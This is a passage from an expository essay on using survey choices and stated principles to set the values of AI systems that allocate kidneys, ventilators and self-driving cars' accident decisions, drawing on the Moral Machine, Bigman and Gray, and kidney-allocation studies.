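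The researchers therefore make most of the moral decision when they choose the features. Because the survey left out dependents and criminal record, the program could not use either. Freedman's thesis suggests that a larger survey could include controversial features such as a criminal record to learn how they affect people's choices, even if the final system does not use them. Leaving a feature out of the final system would be simple if each feature had an explicit weight. For example, a designer could set the weight of age to zero, and two patients who differed only in age would then have the same score. If the model instead has one score for each whole patient, it has no separate age weight to remove, so the designer would have to fit a new model.

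The votes are little help in deciding which weights to set to zero. When the only difference between two patients was skin cancer in remission, 258 of the 289 respondents chose the healthy one. Some of them may have thought the cancer should make no difference, but the survey required them to pick somebody.

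## What people choose when equal treatment is an option

Some of the 258 people who passed over the patient with skin cancer in remission might have preferred to toss a coin. Researchers can find out by offering a coin toss as a third answer, which can change the results a lot. The best-known argument about this concerns self-driving cars.

### The Moral Machine and the German rule

The Moral Machine is a website, launched in 2016, where visitors decide whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Visitors saw 13 accidents per session and had to choose between two outcomes for each. In one accident, the car either stays on course and kills three elderly pedestrians, or swerves and kills its three passengers (a man, a woman and a boy). Visitors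 could not answer that the car should treat everyone alike.

The accidents varied in nine ways, including the number of people, their age, gender, fitness and social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. The researchers had enough decisions to estimate how much each factor changed a character's chance of survival. Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. A young character's chance of being spared was 49 percentage points higher than an older character's. Since one group or the other had to die, visitors must have spared the young about three times in four. They also favoured executives over homeless people and athletes over overweight people, though less strongly.

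These visitors chose to take part and do not represent any country's population, so Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the results as conclusive. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of countries that includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in Latin America.

A commission appointed by the German transport minister had already taken the opposite view. Rule 9 of the Ethics Commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) strictly prohibits any distinction based on personal features, such as age, gender and physical or mental constitution, when an accident is unavoidable. Yet under the same rule, programming a car to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The Commission reasons that such programming can lower the risk to every road user equally, before anyone knows who will be in the accident. It compares this to compulsory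 vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand. Programming a car to spare the young would not lower everyone's risk equally, because it would move risk onto people who are already old.

Awad and colleagues say that rule 9 clearly clashes with the preference for sparing the young. They don't conclude that governments must follow the public, but they expect a strong backlash the first time a car sacrifices children. The German parliament adopted the core of the rule anyway, in a 2021 law on autonomous driving. Under that law, if a self-driving car cannot avoid endangering one life or another, its accident-avoidance system must not weigh those lives by personal characteristics. The clause is still in the Road Traffic Act, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), as amended in May 2026.

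### Adding a third answer

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, doubted that the public disagreed with the German rule. They recruited 2,352 people in samples that roughly matched the populations of the United States and Britain. About half had to choose, for example, whether cars should kill elderly people to save children or the reverse. The others could also answer that cars should treat the lives of both groups equally.

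The people who had to choose whom to save gave much the same answers as visitors to the Moral Machine, so the sample was not unusually egalitarian. Among those who could also choose equal treatment, it was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer. About 80% wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally. The contrast was sharpest for gender, where 87.7% of the first group chose to save women but 97.9% of the second wanted equal treatment. People were assigned to the groups at random, so almost everyone who chose to save women would presumably have chosen equal treatment if it had been an option.

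People may have chosen "treat equally" because it was the only answer that did not mention killing. Bigman and Gray therefore asked 843 more Americans, with a third answer saying that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose that answer for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%). Lawfulness was the exception, with 53.1% wanting to spare people who were obeying the law over people who were breaking it.

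In a third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars to allow on the road. One based its decisions only on circumstances, such as how many people it could save, while the other also used features such as age, gender and status. The first car received 89.9% of the votes. This is weak evidence about age alone, because anyone who accepted age but objected to gender or status would also have rejected the second car.

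Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in their *Reply to* Bigman and Gray, argue that the wording made equal treatment sound more appealing. The first study could just as accurately have offered a car that would "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". They point out that when the third answer mentioned killing, its share fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. The wording may not explain the whole fall, because the second study also used a different kind of sample. Even a fall of 27 points from about 80% would leave a slim majority for treating children and elderly people alike.

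The reply also reports new data from the Moral Machine. After their 13 decisions, visitors could open a page with a slider for each of the nine factors. The age slider ran from a baby to an elderly person, and leaving it in the middle meant equal treatment. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, the middle was the most common position for gender and fitness, but not for age, where most people still leaned towards saving the young. Choices and sliders clearly disagreed only on social status, where people had favoured high-status characters in their choices but set the slider to equality. Awad and colleagues suspect that those choices reflect an implicit bias that people would not want a car to act on.

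Both teams found that people want cars to ignore gender, fitness and status when they can say so. They disagree mainly about age, and neither team's evidence settles the question. One advantage of the sliders is that the people who used them had also made the choices. But each slider started at a position estimated from that person's choices, so someone who had just spared several children found the age slider already set towards the young. Awad and colleagues also did a separate analysis of only the people who had moved the slider in question. This is a better test, although the starting point can still affect where people stop. Bigman and Gray avoided this problem, but they asked about one feature at a time, so their results can't show how much age matters when it conflicts with something else.

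Awad and colleagues also argue that the two outcomes of every accident differed in at least two ways, so a visitor who thought that age should not count could have ignored it and decided on some other ground. If millions had done so, age would have come last among the nine factors, not third. Its rank shows that visitors used age, but not that they thought a car should. In a group of 100 people, 80 might want equal treatment and 20 might want to save the young. If 55 of the 80 pick the young when they have to pick someone, the young get 75 votes and the old get 25, which is about what the Moral Machine found.

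Offering equal treatment as an option doesn't always lead a majority to choose it. In the ventilator survey by Wilkinson and colleagues, most people chose a clearly younger patient over an older one with equal prospects, even though they could have chosen to toss a coin. They were deciding between two particular patients, while Bigman and Gray's respondents were choosing a policy for every car. Withholding a ventilator may also feel different from programming a car to kill. Either difference could explain why Bigman and Gray's respondents appeared egalitarian about age and those in the ventilator survey didn't.

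### Coin flips between kidney patients

*Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) included the third answer when it asked participants which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking before the diagnosis and number of young dependents. Participants read that the transplant almost always succeeds and that the patient who doesn't get the kidney will probably die within a year. They therefore had no reason to expect the operation to fail because a patient was old, though they could still expect an older patient to live fewer years afterwards.

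In the first study, 62 people could give a kidney to either of two patients or flip a coin, while 60 others had to choose a patient. Both groups judged the same 15 pairs. People who could flip a coin did so in 275 of 930 answers, or 30%. For one pair, 54 of the 60 people without the coin chose the same patient. Of the 62 people who could flip a coin, 35 did, 22 chose that patient and 5 chose the other.

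Adding the option to flip a coin did not change which patient was more popular in any of the study's 15 pairs. The researchers show that it could have, with an invented example in which one patient wins by 10 votes to 6 but loses by 5 to 4 once seven people choose the coin flip instead.

In the group without the coin, the more popular patients got 83% of the votes. The figure would be 77% if people who flip a coin have no preference between the patients, as is commonly assumed, and so split evenly when they have to pick. It would be 89% if they split like everyone else. The result implies that about seven in ten of the coin flips would have become votes for the more popular patient. McElfresh and colleagues statistically reject both assumptions, but their test treats all the answers as independent even though each person gave 15.

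McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who need a kidney and are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other four. When people had to choose, they overwhelmingly picked the lighter drinker, but when they could flip a coin, most did. Many people who flip a coin therefore have a leaning but don't want it to decide who gets the kidney. When people are forced to choose, this slight leaning counts as much as any other vote.

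### Why people flip

McElfresh and colleagues also tried to infer why people chose to flip a coin, using the pattern of each person's answers. In a second study, 132 people each judged 40 random pairs of patients. The patients were aged 25 to 70 and had one to five drinks and up to two dependents. The analysis excluded the 26 people who never flipped a coin.

Their models give each patient a value, which is a weighted sum of the three features. They then give a score to each possible answer, and the chance of an answer depends on its score:

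P(answer) = exp(score of answer) / sum of exp(score) over all three answers

In the model for people who flip a coin when the patients are too similar, each patient's score is that patient's value minus the other's, and the coin's score is a fixed threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1 and the patients' values differ by 0.4. The scores are then 1 for the coin, 0.4 for the higher-valued patient and −0.4 for the other, so the chance of a coin flip is about 56%. If the values differ by 3, that chance falls to 12%.

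In other models, people flip a coin because both patients are deserving (both values are above a threshold) or because neither is (both are below it). The table shows how many people each model fitted best.

| When the person flips a coin | People |
|---|---|
| The patients are too similar | 29 |
| Both are deserving | 22 |
| The patients are very different | 11 |
| Neither is deserving | 8 |
| Neither patient is better on every feature | 0 |
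| Neural network, which gives no reason | 30 |
| Two simpler comparison models | 6 |

No single reason covers everyone. Each person's model was fitted to only 20 answers, so some of these people are probably in the wrong row. The neural network mostly memorised answers, and its typical predictions for answers it had not seen were worse than random guessing. The "both deserving" model also overlaps with the main formula, in which a smaller gap between the patients makes a flip more likely, so some of those 22 people may have flipped because the patients were similar.

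Another 132 people judged the same pairs without the option of flipping a coin. The fitted weights were similar in both groups, which generally favoured younger patients, lighter drinkers and people with more dependents. The coin option therefore seems to affect how often people act on these features more than which patients they favour.

### Four meanings of a coin flip

A person who flips a coin may be acting on the principle that neither age nor drinking gives anyone a better claim to a kidney and that both patients should have the same chance. That person would presumably want an AI system to flip a coin too.

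Someone else may be indifferent because the two patients seem equally good candidates for the kidney. This person would not object if a system broke the tie in some other way.

A third person may be torn between strong reasons on both sides. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, contrast a choice between saving one's mother and saving 1,000 strangers with a choice between an old sandwich and a plastic bag. People may be unable to decide in either case, but only the first involves a conflict. If people in conflict have to answer anyway, they may fall back on one feature. Keswani and colleagues interviewed someone who had to choose between a patient with a dependent and ten years to live and a patient with no dependents and twenty years. This person called the choice "really difficult" and eventually went by the number of years. A model fitted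 to that answer would represent a preference for more years of life but not the doubt.

Finally, people may flip a coin because they don't want to be responsible for someone's death. McElfresh and colleagues suggest that this explains some of the flips in their studies. A designer can learn very little from these flips, because a person who doesn't want to choose may be happy to let a doctor, a committee or a machine choose on the basis of age.

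The models cannot separate these meanings. Someone who rejects all three features on principle would flip a coin every time, and the "too similar" model could fit those answers perfectly with a high threshold. Someone who finds every pair of patients equally good would give the same answers. Hesitation is common enough in kidney studies that Dickerson and colleagues also tested language models for it, and the same ambiguity arises there.

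### How a survey could tell them apart

The simplest approach is to replace the coin option with separate answers, such as "both should have an equal chance", "I don't mind who gets it", "I can't decide" and "someone else should decide". But people may not know their own reasons, and "equal chance" sounds nobler than "I don't mind", so a survey should also check whether people's answers match what they do next.

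Suppose someone flips a coin between a parent of 60 and a childless patient of 40. To find out why, a researcher could repeat the question with the parent aged 57. This small advantage should lead an indifferent person to choose the parent, but a person torn between age and children would probably still flip. If both patients were then childless, the torn person should choose the younger one, while someone who objects to using age should keep flipping even if the patients are 30 and 70. To detect people who are avoiding responsibility, the researcher could say that a committee will decide and ask what rule it should follow. People who flipped only to avoid choosing can now favour the younger patient, while those who believe in equal chances should still ask for the coin.

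These tests would misclassify some people. A person who ignores small differences might not react to a three-year difference, so they would look torn when they were indifferent. The researcher would have to try differences of several sizes and repeat some questions to see whether the answers were stable.

Extra answer options need not make a survey longer. In simulations, Flanigan and Si found that a program needed considerably fewer questions to learn a person's preferences when that person could report being undecided. Offering separate options for conflict and indifference reduced the number of questions, as did offering a single option for both.

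Some views about equality cannot be expressed in answers about single pairs, even when people can choose a coin flip. A person may want older patients to get a fair share of kidneys overall, without minding who wins any one comparison. Whether a 70-year-old should get this kidney then depends on who got the others, which respondents aren't told. Flanigan and Si prove that a method that treats each comparison separately can leave no sign of the strongest preferences of this kind, so researchers would have to ask people about the whole rule as well as about pairs of patients.

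## Why choices can depart from stated principles

Lok Chan, the lead author of the British ventilator surveys, and three co-authors asked 445 people which of two patients should get a kidney (chapter in *Responsibility and Healthcare*, 2024, edited by Davies, De Marco and colleagues). The patients had the same life expectancy and prospect of recovery, but one had drunk heavily until the diagnosis and the other never had. Two other cases replaced the drinking with drug abuse or smoking. Respondents could choose either patient or decide at random. About 68% of answers gave the kidney to the patient without the habit, 29% left it to chance and 3% gave it to the patient who had given the habit up.

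The same people rated, on a seven-point scale, whether it would be unfair for a doctor to decide on the basis of the habit. Their average rating was about 3.9, almost exactly neutral, yet they used the habit in two thirds of their answers.

Chan's team also varied what the patients had known about the danger to their kidneys. Each respondent read one of three versions, and the table gives averages over the three habits. "Own fault" means agreement that, if the other patient got the kidney because of the habit, the patient with the habit had only themselves to blame.

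| What the patients knew about the risk | Kidney to the patient without the habit | Random choice | Own fault (1–7) | Unfair to use the habit (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They knew | 71% | 23% | 5.13 | 3.8 |
| They didn't know but could easily have found out | 70% | 28% | 4.77 | 3.9 |
| They didn't know and couldn't easily have found out | 62% | 37% | 4.57 | 4.0 |

Blame depended mainly on whether the patient had actually known the relevant fact, while the choice of who got the kidney depended on whether the patient could have known it. Patients who had failed to look up an easily available fact were blamed less than those who knew it, but missed out on the kidney just as often. The difference in blame between the last two rows is too small to distinguish from chance, so blame and choices may be more closely related than this suggests.

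What the patients knew made no detectable difference to the fairness ratings. The more control respondents thought people have over drinking, drug use and smoking, the less unfair they found it to take these habits into account.

Even when the patients had no easy way of learning about the risk, respondents passed over the patient with the habit in 62% of answers. Chan's team could not tell whether respondents were thinking of the risk to the kidneys or to health in general, and a smoker who had never heard that smoking can damage the kidneys had presumably heard that it can cause lung cancer.

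### Why averages can't convict anyone

The averages don't show that anyone used a criterion they considered unfair. Suppose that 68 out of 100 people give the kidney to the patient without the habit and 32 do not. If the 68 rate the criterion 2.9 for unfairness on average and the 32 rate it 6, the overall average is 3.9 and everybody may have acted on what they believe. The average is also 3.9 if 48 people rate it 6 and 52 rate it 2, but then at least 16 people must have used a criterion they called unfair, because 68 and 48 add up to 116 and there are only 100 people.

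Chan's respondents answered both questions, so their individual answers could show which explanation is closer to the truth. The chapter relates their choices to their ratings of fault but not to their ratings of unfairness.

Two other kidney studies asked the same people to state their principles and to make choices, but they had only 20 and 132 respondents, and neither reports how many people rejected a feature on principle and then used it when choosing. These studies therefore don't show how common the conflict is. They are more useful for working out why it happens, which matters to anyone building an AI system because the right response depends on the cause.

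### Using a feature for what it indicates

One of the 20 people interviewed by Keswani and colleagues had said that the number of hours a patient could work after a transplant should not count. Faced with two patients, the same person hesitated over their working hours, "even though I said that shouldn't matter", because the hours seemed to indicate quality of life. Most interviewees who called working hours irrelevant did ignore them. The person's two judgments may not conflict, because someone can object to denying a patient a kidney for being less productive and still want it to go to the patient whose life it would benefit most. People who give medical reasons for counting age are also using it as a sign of how much a patient would benefit.

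Proxy use is a less convincing explanation of the choices about drinking, drugs and smoking. In an earlier experiment for the Davies and colleagues volume, Chan's team asked 188 people about patients who had lost out on a kidney because of an unhealthy habit. Respondents held patients who had continued the habit after diagnosis more responsible for going without a kidney than those who had stopped, by 0.79 points on a five-point scale. Stopping made no significant difference to ratings of the patient's responsibility for the habit or the disease. But someone who keeps drinking with failing kidneys may well damage a new one, so respondents could have been predicting how the transplant would turn out as well as assigning blame.

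The later experiment gave respondents little reason to use a patient's past habit to predict how the patient would do. Every patient with a habit had stopped, and respondents read that a relapse was unlikely and that both patients had equal prospects. Some may not have believed this, just as some of the Dutch interviewees didn't believe what they read about breast surgery. But respondents who blamed the patient more were also more likely to give the kidney to the other one, which suggests that many held the habit against the patient regardless of what it implied about the patient's prospects.

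A designer can test whether people are using a feature as a proxy by showing them the information it may stand for and asking them to choose again. If a kidney patient's working hours matter to respondents only as a sign of quality of life, the hours should carry almost no weight once respondents can see each patient's quality of life. By the respondents' own standards, a system that keeps the old weight will wrongly treat some patients, such as someone who can't work but would live well with a new kidney.

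### Biases that people would disown

Three of the interviewees hoped AI could be more objective than they were, because they thought they were biased towards certain patients. Some people worry, for example, that being a parent makes them favour patients with children. An AI system trained on their choices would learn the preference they distrust. Their stated judgment seems a better guide to what they want than their choices, as it may be for the Moral Machine visitors who spared executives and then set the slider for social status to equality.

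Distrusting a preference doesn't prove that it is mistaken. Parents may give weight to whether someone has dependents because they are biased towards people like themselves, or because they know what losing a parent would mean for a child. Designers who label every awkward preference a bias can end up replacing respondents' values with their own.

The choices against former drinkers and smokers don't look like a bias of this kind, since respondents openly agreed that those patients were at fault. But as Chan's team point out, people may have blamed the patient first and chosen accordingly, or chosen first and then found fault to justify the choice. The researchers suggest changing the order of the questions. If people chose at random much more often after considering whether the habit was a fair criterion, that would be some evidence that the usual choices were hasty, although the question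 itself might also make them think of unfairness.

A more direct approach would be to show people what their choices imply. A designer could tell a respondent, "In otherwise equal cases you chose the parent nine times out of ten," and ask whether an AI system should do the same. If the respondent says no, the designer has a reason to give parenthood no weight. If the respondent says yes and can explain why, the apparent bias may be a principle they left out when asked to state their principles.

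### Answers that change from day to day

If a person's principles stay the same but their answers to the same question change, at least one answer must contradict those principles. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) showed people the same pairs of kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks, changing only the order in which the details appeared. In the larger of their two studies, with 52 people, respondents gave their usual answer more than 99% of the time when one patient had an obvious advantage. In three pairs that divided the group, they departed from their usual answer 12% to 14% of the time. Only five people gave the same answer every time on all six repeated pairs.

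Much of the apparent noise in people's choices comes from deciding close calls differently on different days, and carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause. When asked to confirm their choices on repeated pairs, respondents went back less than 2% of the time. They also spent longer on answers that broke with their usual choice. For one pair, those answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for the usual ones. People wavered most when their other choices implied that they valued the two patients about equally.

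*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, found much the same among 404 people who had completed at least three of five sessions. The patients differed in eight features, including child dependents, drinking, violent crimes and the ability to work. On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated pair 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when more features favoured different patients. These percentages cannot exceed 50%, because a person's usual answer is the one they gave more often, so an average of 20% is further from perfect consistency than it may sound.

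Some of the change was systematic. The steadier respondents relied increasingly on their most important feature as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired or working out what they really thought. A designer would want to ignore the later answers if respondents were tired but give them priority if respondents were working out their views, and the choices alone don't show which it was. In the interviews, two people changed their minds about dependents when they had to give reasons, which is closer to learning than to noise.

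Inconsistency of this size can't explain the choices about former drinkers and smokers. If everyone in that experiment had believed the habit should make no difference and wanted a random choice, but slipped up one time in five, at most 20% of answers would have favoured the patient without the habit. In fact, 68% did. In a forced choice, random slips push the result towards an even split, so they make a feature look less important than it is.

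When a few answers happen to line up with a feature that the person ignores, the fitted model can show a weak effect of that feature. Boerstler and colleagues show how much error can come from the modelling. They fitted a separate model to each session and compared the predictions of models for the same person. With the simpler type of model, the predictions agreed on about 83% of possible pairs. For an imaginary respondent who followed a fixed rule without deviating, the agreement was still only 89%. Well over half of the disagreement would therefore have arisen even if the person had been perfectly consistent.

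Before telling people they use a feature they claim to reject, a designer should repeat the questions on different days and check that the feature's weight in their choices is too large to be due to chance. A system that follows choices will also serve some people worse than others. One of the models that Keswani and colleagues trained had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one.

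### Views that people may not admit

Some people may know that they count a criminal record or a patient's age but prefer not to say so. If this is common, people's choices should depend on features that they leave out of their own accounts. The five-session study allows a partial check. At the end, the 132 people who had completed every session rated each feature's influence on their choices from −3 to 3 and ranked the eight features. They could also describe their strategy in their own words. The researchers compared these reports with each feature's importance in a model of the same person's choices.

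Some people seem to have claimed to consider more features than they did, rather than hiding any they used. The scores were furthest from the choices among the respondents with the steadiest answers. According to Keswani and colleagues, this is probably because these respondents used very few features but still reported others as relevant.

The evidence for this is thin. The difference between the groups was only just statistically significant, and it did not appear when the researchers used the rankings or the written descriptions. The scale may also explain part of the gap between reported importance and choices, because people cannot use it to report that one feature matters twenty times as much as another. Suppose someone decides almost entirely by years of life gained and rates it 3, the maximum, then rates each of the other seven features 1 because it matters a little. Years of life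 gained then accounts for 3 points out of 10, or 30% of the reported importance, even if it settled nearly every choice.

The result also does not rule out that people were reluctant to admit some influences. The measure adds up the gaps for all eight features, so someone who exaggerated the role of medical facts and hid the role of a criminal record would look much like someone who only exaggerated. In addition, the researchers asked people what *had* influenced them, and a respondent can admit that a criminal record did while maintaining that it should not count.

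An old survey method addresses questions that people may not answer honestly. Each respondent secretly tosses a coin, says "yes" if it lands heads and answers truthfully if it lands tails. Researchers can't tell why any one person said "yes", but they can estimate how many people hold the view. If 60 out of 100 people say "yes" when asked whether they would hold a violent crime against a patient, about 50 of them said it because their coin landed heads. The other 10 came from the 50 who answered truthfully, so about 20% hold the view. If only 5% said "yes" when asked openly, reluctance to admit the view would explain most of the gap between what people say and what they choose.

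An AI system that followed the stated principle would then be following what people like to be heard saying, and many of them would privately disagree with its decisions. Other people claim to use more features than they do. They may have wanted to consider all eight but found it too tiring, which would not be a problem for a computer. Or they may have listed features only because the survey did, in which case a system that copied their choices would be more faithful to them than one that weighed all eight.

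### Principles about the whole rule

The explanations so far apply only to principles that tell a person what to choose in each case. Principles about how kidneys should be shared out overall don't do that. One example is *proportionality*, the idea that each group should get a certain share of the benefits. In their July 2026 paper, Flanigan and Si treat proportionality as a judgment about a whole decision rule, meaning what a system would do in every possible case.

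One of their examples shows how this can mislead a survey. Here it is with numbers filled in and with two age groups as the recipients. A hospital has two kidneys, and each can go to a younger or an older patient. A respondent wants 55% of kidneys to go to the young and 45% to the old, and judges any rule by how far it misses those targets:

score = −[(share for the young − 0.55)² + (share for the old − 0.45)²]

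| Who gets the two kidneys | Share for the young | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Two younger patients | 100% | −0.405 |
| One younger and one older patient | 50% | −0.005 |
| Two older patients | 0% | −0.605 |

Giving one kidney to a younger patient and one to an older patient is clearly best. Suppose a survey respondent has to choose who gets the first kidney, and the question doesn't mention the second. If the second goes to an older patient, giving the first to a younger one improves the score by 0.600. If the second goes to a younger patient, giving the first to an older one improves it by 0.400. A respondent who thinks both cases are equally likely and averages over them will choose the younger patient, and will do the same when asked about the second kidney. An AI system that learns from these two answers will give both kidneys to younger patients, although the respondent wanted something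 close to an even split.

If the target is exactly half each, the two improvements are equal and cancel out. The principle then has no effect on the answers, so even a very slight fondness for youth decides every one. This respondent's choices look just like those of someone who cares only about youth.

Testing for *equal treatment*, as Flanigan and Si define it, also takes more than one case. The definition requires a rule to make matching decisions in cases that differ only in a protected trait such as sex. Suppose a father of two is competing for a kidney with a childless woman who has waited longer, and in a second case the sexes are swapped. A rule that favors the parent in both cases treats the sexes equally, and so does one that favors the person who has waited longer, but a rule that favors the man in both cases does not. Someone who chooses the father in the first case may be following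 any of several rules, so we can't tell from that choice alone whether the rule is sexist.

Flanigan and Si's argument is mathematical. They don't measure how many people hold such principles or average in this way when they answer, and they consider only rules that never decide at random. If respondents can toss a coin, someone who wants equal shares can do so every time and expect roughly equal shares over many patients. People may think about both individual decisions and overall policy. When Keswani and colleagues asked interviewees which strategy matched the way they had decided, many mixed up what they had done with what they would recommend as a policy.

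This explanation fits better when the stated principle comes from a question about policy and the choices come from single pairs. It fits the choices about former drinkers and smokers less well, because the fairness question in that experiment was about one doctor choosing between two patients, the same decision respondents had made themselves.

Flanigan and Si propose interpreting people's choices in light of what they say they want from the whole rule. To find that out, a designer could show respondents how many kidneys each age group would get under different rules. Producing the distribution they prefer may require a different kind of AI system. A system that compares each pair of patients in isolation can't deliberately keep to a 55:45 split, because it has no record of who received the earlier kidneys. The new system would also need data on patients' ages, so a designer who removed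 age from the data to protect older patients would rule out this way of protecting them.

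## Whether choices or stated principles should have the last word

Some conflicts between choices and principles disappear once a researcher looks into them. A respondent may have been using working hours as a sign of quality of life, or may give a different answer the next day. But suppose people know both patients' prospects, have had time to think, and still say that age should not count while giving the kidney to the 30-year-old. The system's designer then has to decide whether it will follow their choice or their stated principle.

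Neither people's choices nor their stated principles prove who ought to get the kidney. In their chapter for the volume edited by Davies and colleagues, Chan's team say that no one can draw moral conclusions from surveys like theirs. Most of their respondents counted past drinking against a patient, but they could all be mistaken. The dispute is about how much influence such opinions should have anyway.

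### Why follow the choices

Chan's team give two reasons for keeping hospital policy close to public opinion. People who pay for a public hospital may have a right to limit what it does, and a hospital that strays too far from local moral standards may lose the trust it needs to serve its patients. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg add that the public can have valid moral concerns that experts don't share.

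These are good reasons to listen to the public, but they don't favour choices over stated judgments, because the same taxpayers supply both. The need for trust may even favour stated judgments. People judge a hospital by what they hear about its policy, and many might dislike hearing that "older patients get lower priority" even if they would have chosen the younger patient themselves. Paying tax is also an awkward basis for a say in kidney policy, since some of the sickest patients cannot work and pay little tax. It seems better to give a say to anyone who may one day need a kidney.

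Principles are often too vague to decide anything, and this does favour choices. Freedman and colleagues doubt that anyone can simply program a moral theory into a computer. Ethicists disagree about which theory to use, the theories conflict in practice, and a computer might carry out the instruction "Minimize harm" by killing everybody. More modest principles are also vague, though less so. A committee can agree that waiting time and expected benefit should both count and still not know whether eight years on the waiting list outweigh four extra years of life. People's choices between patients give an answer, and it is not obvious that doctors could give a better one. Freedman and colleagues remark that medical training doesn't seem especially helpful for judging how much a patient's dependents should matter.

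They are equally wary of a computer that learns from examples with no theory, because it might pick up superficial patterns and could not explain its decisions. Their hybrid method selects features using stated judgments and sets the weights using choices. Nobody thinks the colour of a patient's shirt is relevant, so they leave it out. Choices therefore have the last word, but only on features that stated judgments have already admitted. This works well for a feature that nearly everyone rejects, but it doesn't help with age, which most respondents accept and some professional guidance restricts.

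Chan's team also use the choices less directly, to show what defenders of a moral theory need to explain. Act consequentialists hold that the right act is the one that makes the future go best, so a patient's past drinking can matter only as evidence of what will happen next. Most respondents held past drinking against patients even when their prospects were as good as anyone's. Chan's team don't think this refutes act consequentialism, but they say its defenders have to explain why the popular view is wrong and how so many people came to hold it. Rule consequentialists, who judge general rules by their effects, have less to explain because they can side with the public if a well-known rule against heavy drinkers would discourage heavy drinking. The surveys don't show whether it would.

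Anyone who says that age should never count likewise has to explain away public judgments that it should, which is harder when the evidence for those judgments is better. A lopsided vote for the younger patient is fairly easy to explain away if nobody could choose a coin toss. The view of the Canadians who still defended priority for people with more stages of life ahead of them, after a day of training and a group deliberation, is harder to dismiss.

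### Why defer to the principles

One argument for principles is that people think harder about them. A professional body can spend weeks on a rule, take legal advice and look for cases in which the rule would give the wrong result, while respondents to the kidney survey took an average of seven minutes to make all 28 choices. But a stated principle isn't always more considered than a choice. The people who named relevant features in an online form for Freedman and colleagues took only nine minutes on average.

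Principles also apply to everyone alike. A hospital that adopts "age alone should not count" commits itself before it knows who will need a kidney, so its staff can't make an exception for a patient they like. This is a strong argument against leaving the decision to a tired surgeon, but a weaker one against an algorithm, which also applies the same weights to everyone. The better objection to the algorithm is that its weights may come from people who stand to lose little by them. Few respondents to the kidney survey can have been near 70, so almost nobody in the majority that favoured the young would soon be disadvantaged by that preference.

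A third argument is that hospitals can publish either principles or weights, but patients can contest principles more easily. A patient who loses out under a principle can argue that the reason behind it doesn't apply to them. If a patient loses out because being 70 multiplies the score by 0.089, the hospital can say only that this number best fits the choices of 289 people. When the BMA had to clarify its pandemic guidance, it could explain that age matters as a sign of likely survival and not in itself. Nobody could explain a fitted weight that way without first finding out why people chose as they did.

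The chance to object matters most when a system holds patients responsible for their illness. Critics told Chan's team that denying someone a kidney because they used to drink is like punishing them without a trial. The team replies that a court decides whether to punish one person, whereas a doctor decides which of two people to help and need not condemn the other. Nobody would refuse a former drinker a kidney that no one else needed. The team suggests presuming that patients are responsible for their habits but letting them argue for an exception. This response addresses the comparison with punishment better than the worry about evidence, because a patient too ill or too poorly informed to argue would be denied a kidney without anyone having established that they were responsible.

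Stated principles can rule out a feature without settling how much weight the others should get. The principle that age alone should not count, for example, doesn't determine how to weigh expected survival against waiting time. A designer who follows it will still need people's choices, or a committee, to set those weights.

### Letting each correct the other

Perhaps neither choices nor stated principles should automatically take priority. In 1951, the philosopher John Rawls outlined a method later called *reflective equilibrium*. A person starts with principles and judgments about particular cases, looks for conflicts, and revises whichever seems less secure until the two fit together. In the "wide" form, the person must also consider background theories, such as scientific theories of ageing.

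Someone may believe that age alone should not count but still give the kidney to the 30-year-old. They could resolve the conflict by giving up the choice and tossing a coin, or by changing the principle to "people who have had less life should go first". But that principle also favours a patient of 71 over one of 72, and when British respondents had to allocate a ventilator between two such patients, most tossed a coin. So the person might revise the principle again, to "a large difference in age should count and a small one should not", and would then have to say whether ten years is large. These revisions make the principle more precise than "age alone should not count" and give the choice a reason.

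The method doesn't determine whether to revise the principle or the choice. Two people who start with the same conflict can resolve it differently, one by dropping the principle and the other by dropping the choice, and each may then hold a consistent view. That may be acceptable for individuals, but a hospital needs one policy for everybody, so it also needs a way to choose between the two results.

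### Correcting for ignorance, confusion and bias

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would keep the public's judgments but correct them first. They take the idea from Thurgood Marshall, a US Supreme Court justice, who argued in the 1970s that Americans knew too little about the death penalty for their support to matter much, and that they would reject it if they knew more. Similarly, an AI system might predict what people would say about who should receive a kidney if they were informed, rational and impartial. Philosophers call such a person an ideal observer.

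The proposed experiments would measure the effect of ignorance by giving people different amounts of information and seeing how their choices changed. To look for confusion, researchers would describe patients by three, six or nine features. If someone gives a feature great weight only when there are nine, the person may have been overwhelmed, although Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit that the feature may matter more in combination with the others. To reduce bias, researchers would leave out features that people agree are irrelevant, such as race. They would then check whether black and white patients with otherwise similar features fare equally well, and correct any gap.

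They call the general method "artificial improved democracy" and deny that it imposes outside standards on anyone. People already criticise one another's moral judgments as ignorant, confused or biased, so correcting for these faults holds them to standards they accept.

### Who decides what counts as a correction

Even if everyone accepts that standard, somebody has to choose which facts to give people. A researcher who tells respondents that a tendency to addiction can run in families might make them more lenient towards heavy drinkers, while one who tells them that some patients go back to drinking after a transplant might make them harsher. Both facts are true and relevant. Giving people both would be fairer, but there are many more such facts, and whoever chooses among them influences what the "informed" public thinks.

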